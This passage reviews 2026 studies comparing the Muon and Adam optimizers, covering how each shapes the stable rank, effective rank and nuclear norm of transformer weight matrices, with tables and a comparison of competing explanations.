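In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two copies of NanoChat, a 561-million-parameter language model, on the same 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned the Adam run until the two models had similar benchmark scores. The query, key and value matrices had a notably higher average stable rank in the Muon model. Each model fine-tuned best with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

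The result also holds outside language. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) trained three networks to classify three-dimensional shapes, and in each of them most layers had a higher stable rank and effective rank under Muon than under Adam. The result also depends on how much the optimizer flattens the singular values of the update. *Muonᵖ* (2026) flattens them only partly, and the effective rank of the weights fell much more sharply than under Muon. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that the distribution of singular values in the weights settles during pretraining under both Muon and Adam, but afterwards varies about ten times less under Muon.

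*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), which an AI system wrote except for one section, compares the two optimizers on a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT model, trained for 5,000 steps with the same learning rate and weight decay for both. Averaged over the attention matrices, the entropy of the singular values was 0.38 higher under Muon, which corresponds to an effective rank about 1.5 times as high. The paper also reports the nuclear norm and the size-independent ratio ‖W‖*²/‖W‖² for the attention input matrix.

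| Attention input matrix | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 386.0 | 655.7 |
| ‖W‖*²/‖W‖² | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| Frobenius norm these imply | about 82 | about 86 |

The two matrices are almost the same size, so the gap in nuclear norm comes from the shape of the spectrum. Both spectra are also far more concentrated than that of a random matrix with 768 singular values, for which the ratio would be above 550. The figures come from one run per optimizer.

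In a second comparison, the same researchers trained a small vision transformer on photographs. AdamW performed better than Muon on these images, although Muon had performed better on text. Muon kept the stable rank high in both cases. AdamW lowered it sharply on text but not on images, so AdamW does not concentrate singular values on every kind of data.

Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens and raised only some of the update's singular values to one, either those above a threshold or those below it. All the values were far below one before this change, so the chosen directions always grew relative to the others.

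| Directions raised to one | Effective rank of the weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| All (Muon) | Stays high | 3.280 |
| All but the few strongest | Like Muon's | 3.309 |
| The same, with a lower threshold | Like Muon's | 3.409 |
| None (AdamW, with a gradual start) | Falls heavily | 3.396 |
| Only the strongest | Falls most | 3.714 |

To first order, an update Δ changes the singular value sᵢ by uᵢᵀΔvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors, so only the part of the update aligned with the matrix's existing singular directions changes the spectrum. Goyal and Ramkumar found that the strongest directions of the update are the most aligned. Shrinking them relative to the rest keeps the weights' spectrum flat. But a flat spectrum does not explain why Muon works well, since AdamW reached a lower loss than one of the variants that kept Muon's rank.

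### Muon's end point is not the smallest nuclear norm

Muon's step is the best one under a limit on the spectral norm, and the nuclear norm is defined by maximising over matrices with that limit. This connection may give Muon a preference for a small nuclear norm. Qu and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with one input x and one target y, Muon without momentum goes from zero to yxᵀ/‖x‖², which has the smallest spectral norm of all solutions. A simplified version of Adam goes to the solution whose largest entry is smallest. Both solutions have rank one. Muon's also has the smallest nuclear norm, so this example cannot show which of the two norms Muon favours.

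With more measurements, Muon clearly does not minimize the nuclear norm. Beneventano and colleagues tested it on ten small matrix-sensing problems, in which many matrices fit a few random weighted sums of the entries. Its solutions had between 1.29 and 2.02 times the smallest possible nuclear norm. On a 20 by 20 matrix with 50 measurements, the nuclear norm settled at about 20.3, against a minimum of 14.1. Gradient descent with steps of matching size did not reproduce Muon's behaviour, so that behaviour depends on how Muon flattens the singular values of its updates, not just on step length. For a given Frobenius norm and rank, equal singular values give the largest nuclear norm, so a preference for flat spectra works against a small nuclear norm.

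These runs trained the matrix directly. Gradient descent does not minimise the nuclear norm in that setting either, because its claimed bias towards a low nuclear norm requires the matrix to be a product of two trained factors. The result shows that Muon does not minimise the nuclear norm of each weight matrix, but it does not show how Muon affects the product of a head's query and key matrices.

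### Which accounts can hold together

| Accounts | Experiment that separates them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm and gradients | Look at matrices outside attention products, and train without weight decay | Gate-projections are strongly concentrated |
| Nuclear norm and data | Keep the data fixed and vary the weight decay | The rank of attention products falls as decay rises |
| Nuclear norm and optimizer | Keep data and decay fixed and change the optimizer | The nuclear norm of one matrix type is 1.7 times as high under Muon |
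| Gradients and data | Train on inputs that vary equally in all directions | No transformer result among these studies |
| Gradients and optimizer | Keep the update's directions and change their strengths | The weights' rank follows the strengths |
| Data and optimizer | Train with both optimizers on both kinds of data | AdamW lowers stable rank on text but not on images; Muon preserves it on both |

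The data explanation is compatible with the nuclear-norm explanation. Under a nuclear-norm penalty, a head keeps only the directions in which the loss gradient is large enough to offset the penalty, and the data determine how many there are. The logical derivations could have lowered stable rank in this way, so *Logic Before Language* does not favour either explanation. Raising weight decay on fixed data also lowers the rank of attention products, so data are not the only cause.

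The gradient and nuclear norm explanations partly overlap. In greedy rank growth, gradients make the strong directions of a matrix product grow first, and training sometimes ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The two explanations differ when the weights are not trained as a product and there is no penalty. The data explanation also overlaps with the gradient one, because concentrated inputs limit the rank of the gradient.

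The optimizer results are the hardest to reconcile with the nuclear norm explanation. The identity between weight decay and the nuclear norm describes the minima of a penalised loss, which do not depend on how training reaches them. If pretraining got close to these minima, AdamW and Muon should leave similar spectra. Instead, Muon gave higher effective rank both in the optimizer sweep of *Spectral Weight Decay* and in the newer runs. However, all these comparisons measured weight matrices separately. A direct test would compare the nuclear norms of the combined key-query matrices from the two optimizers, at equal loss and over a range of decay strengths.
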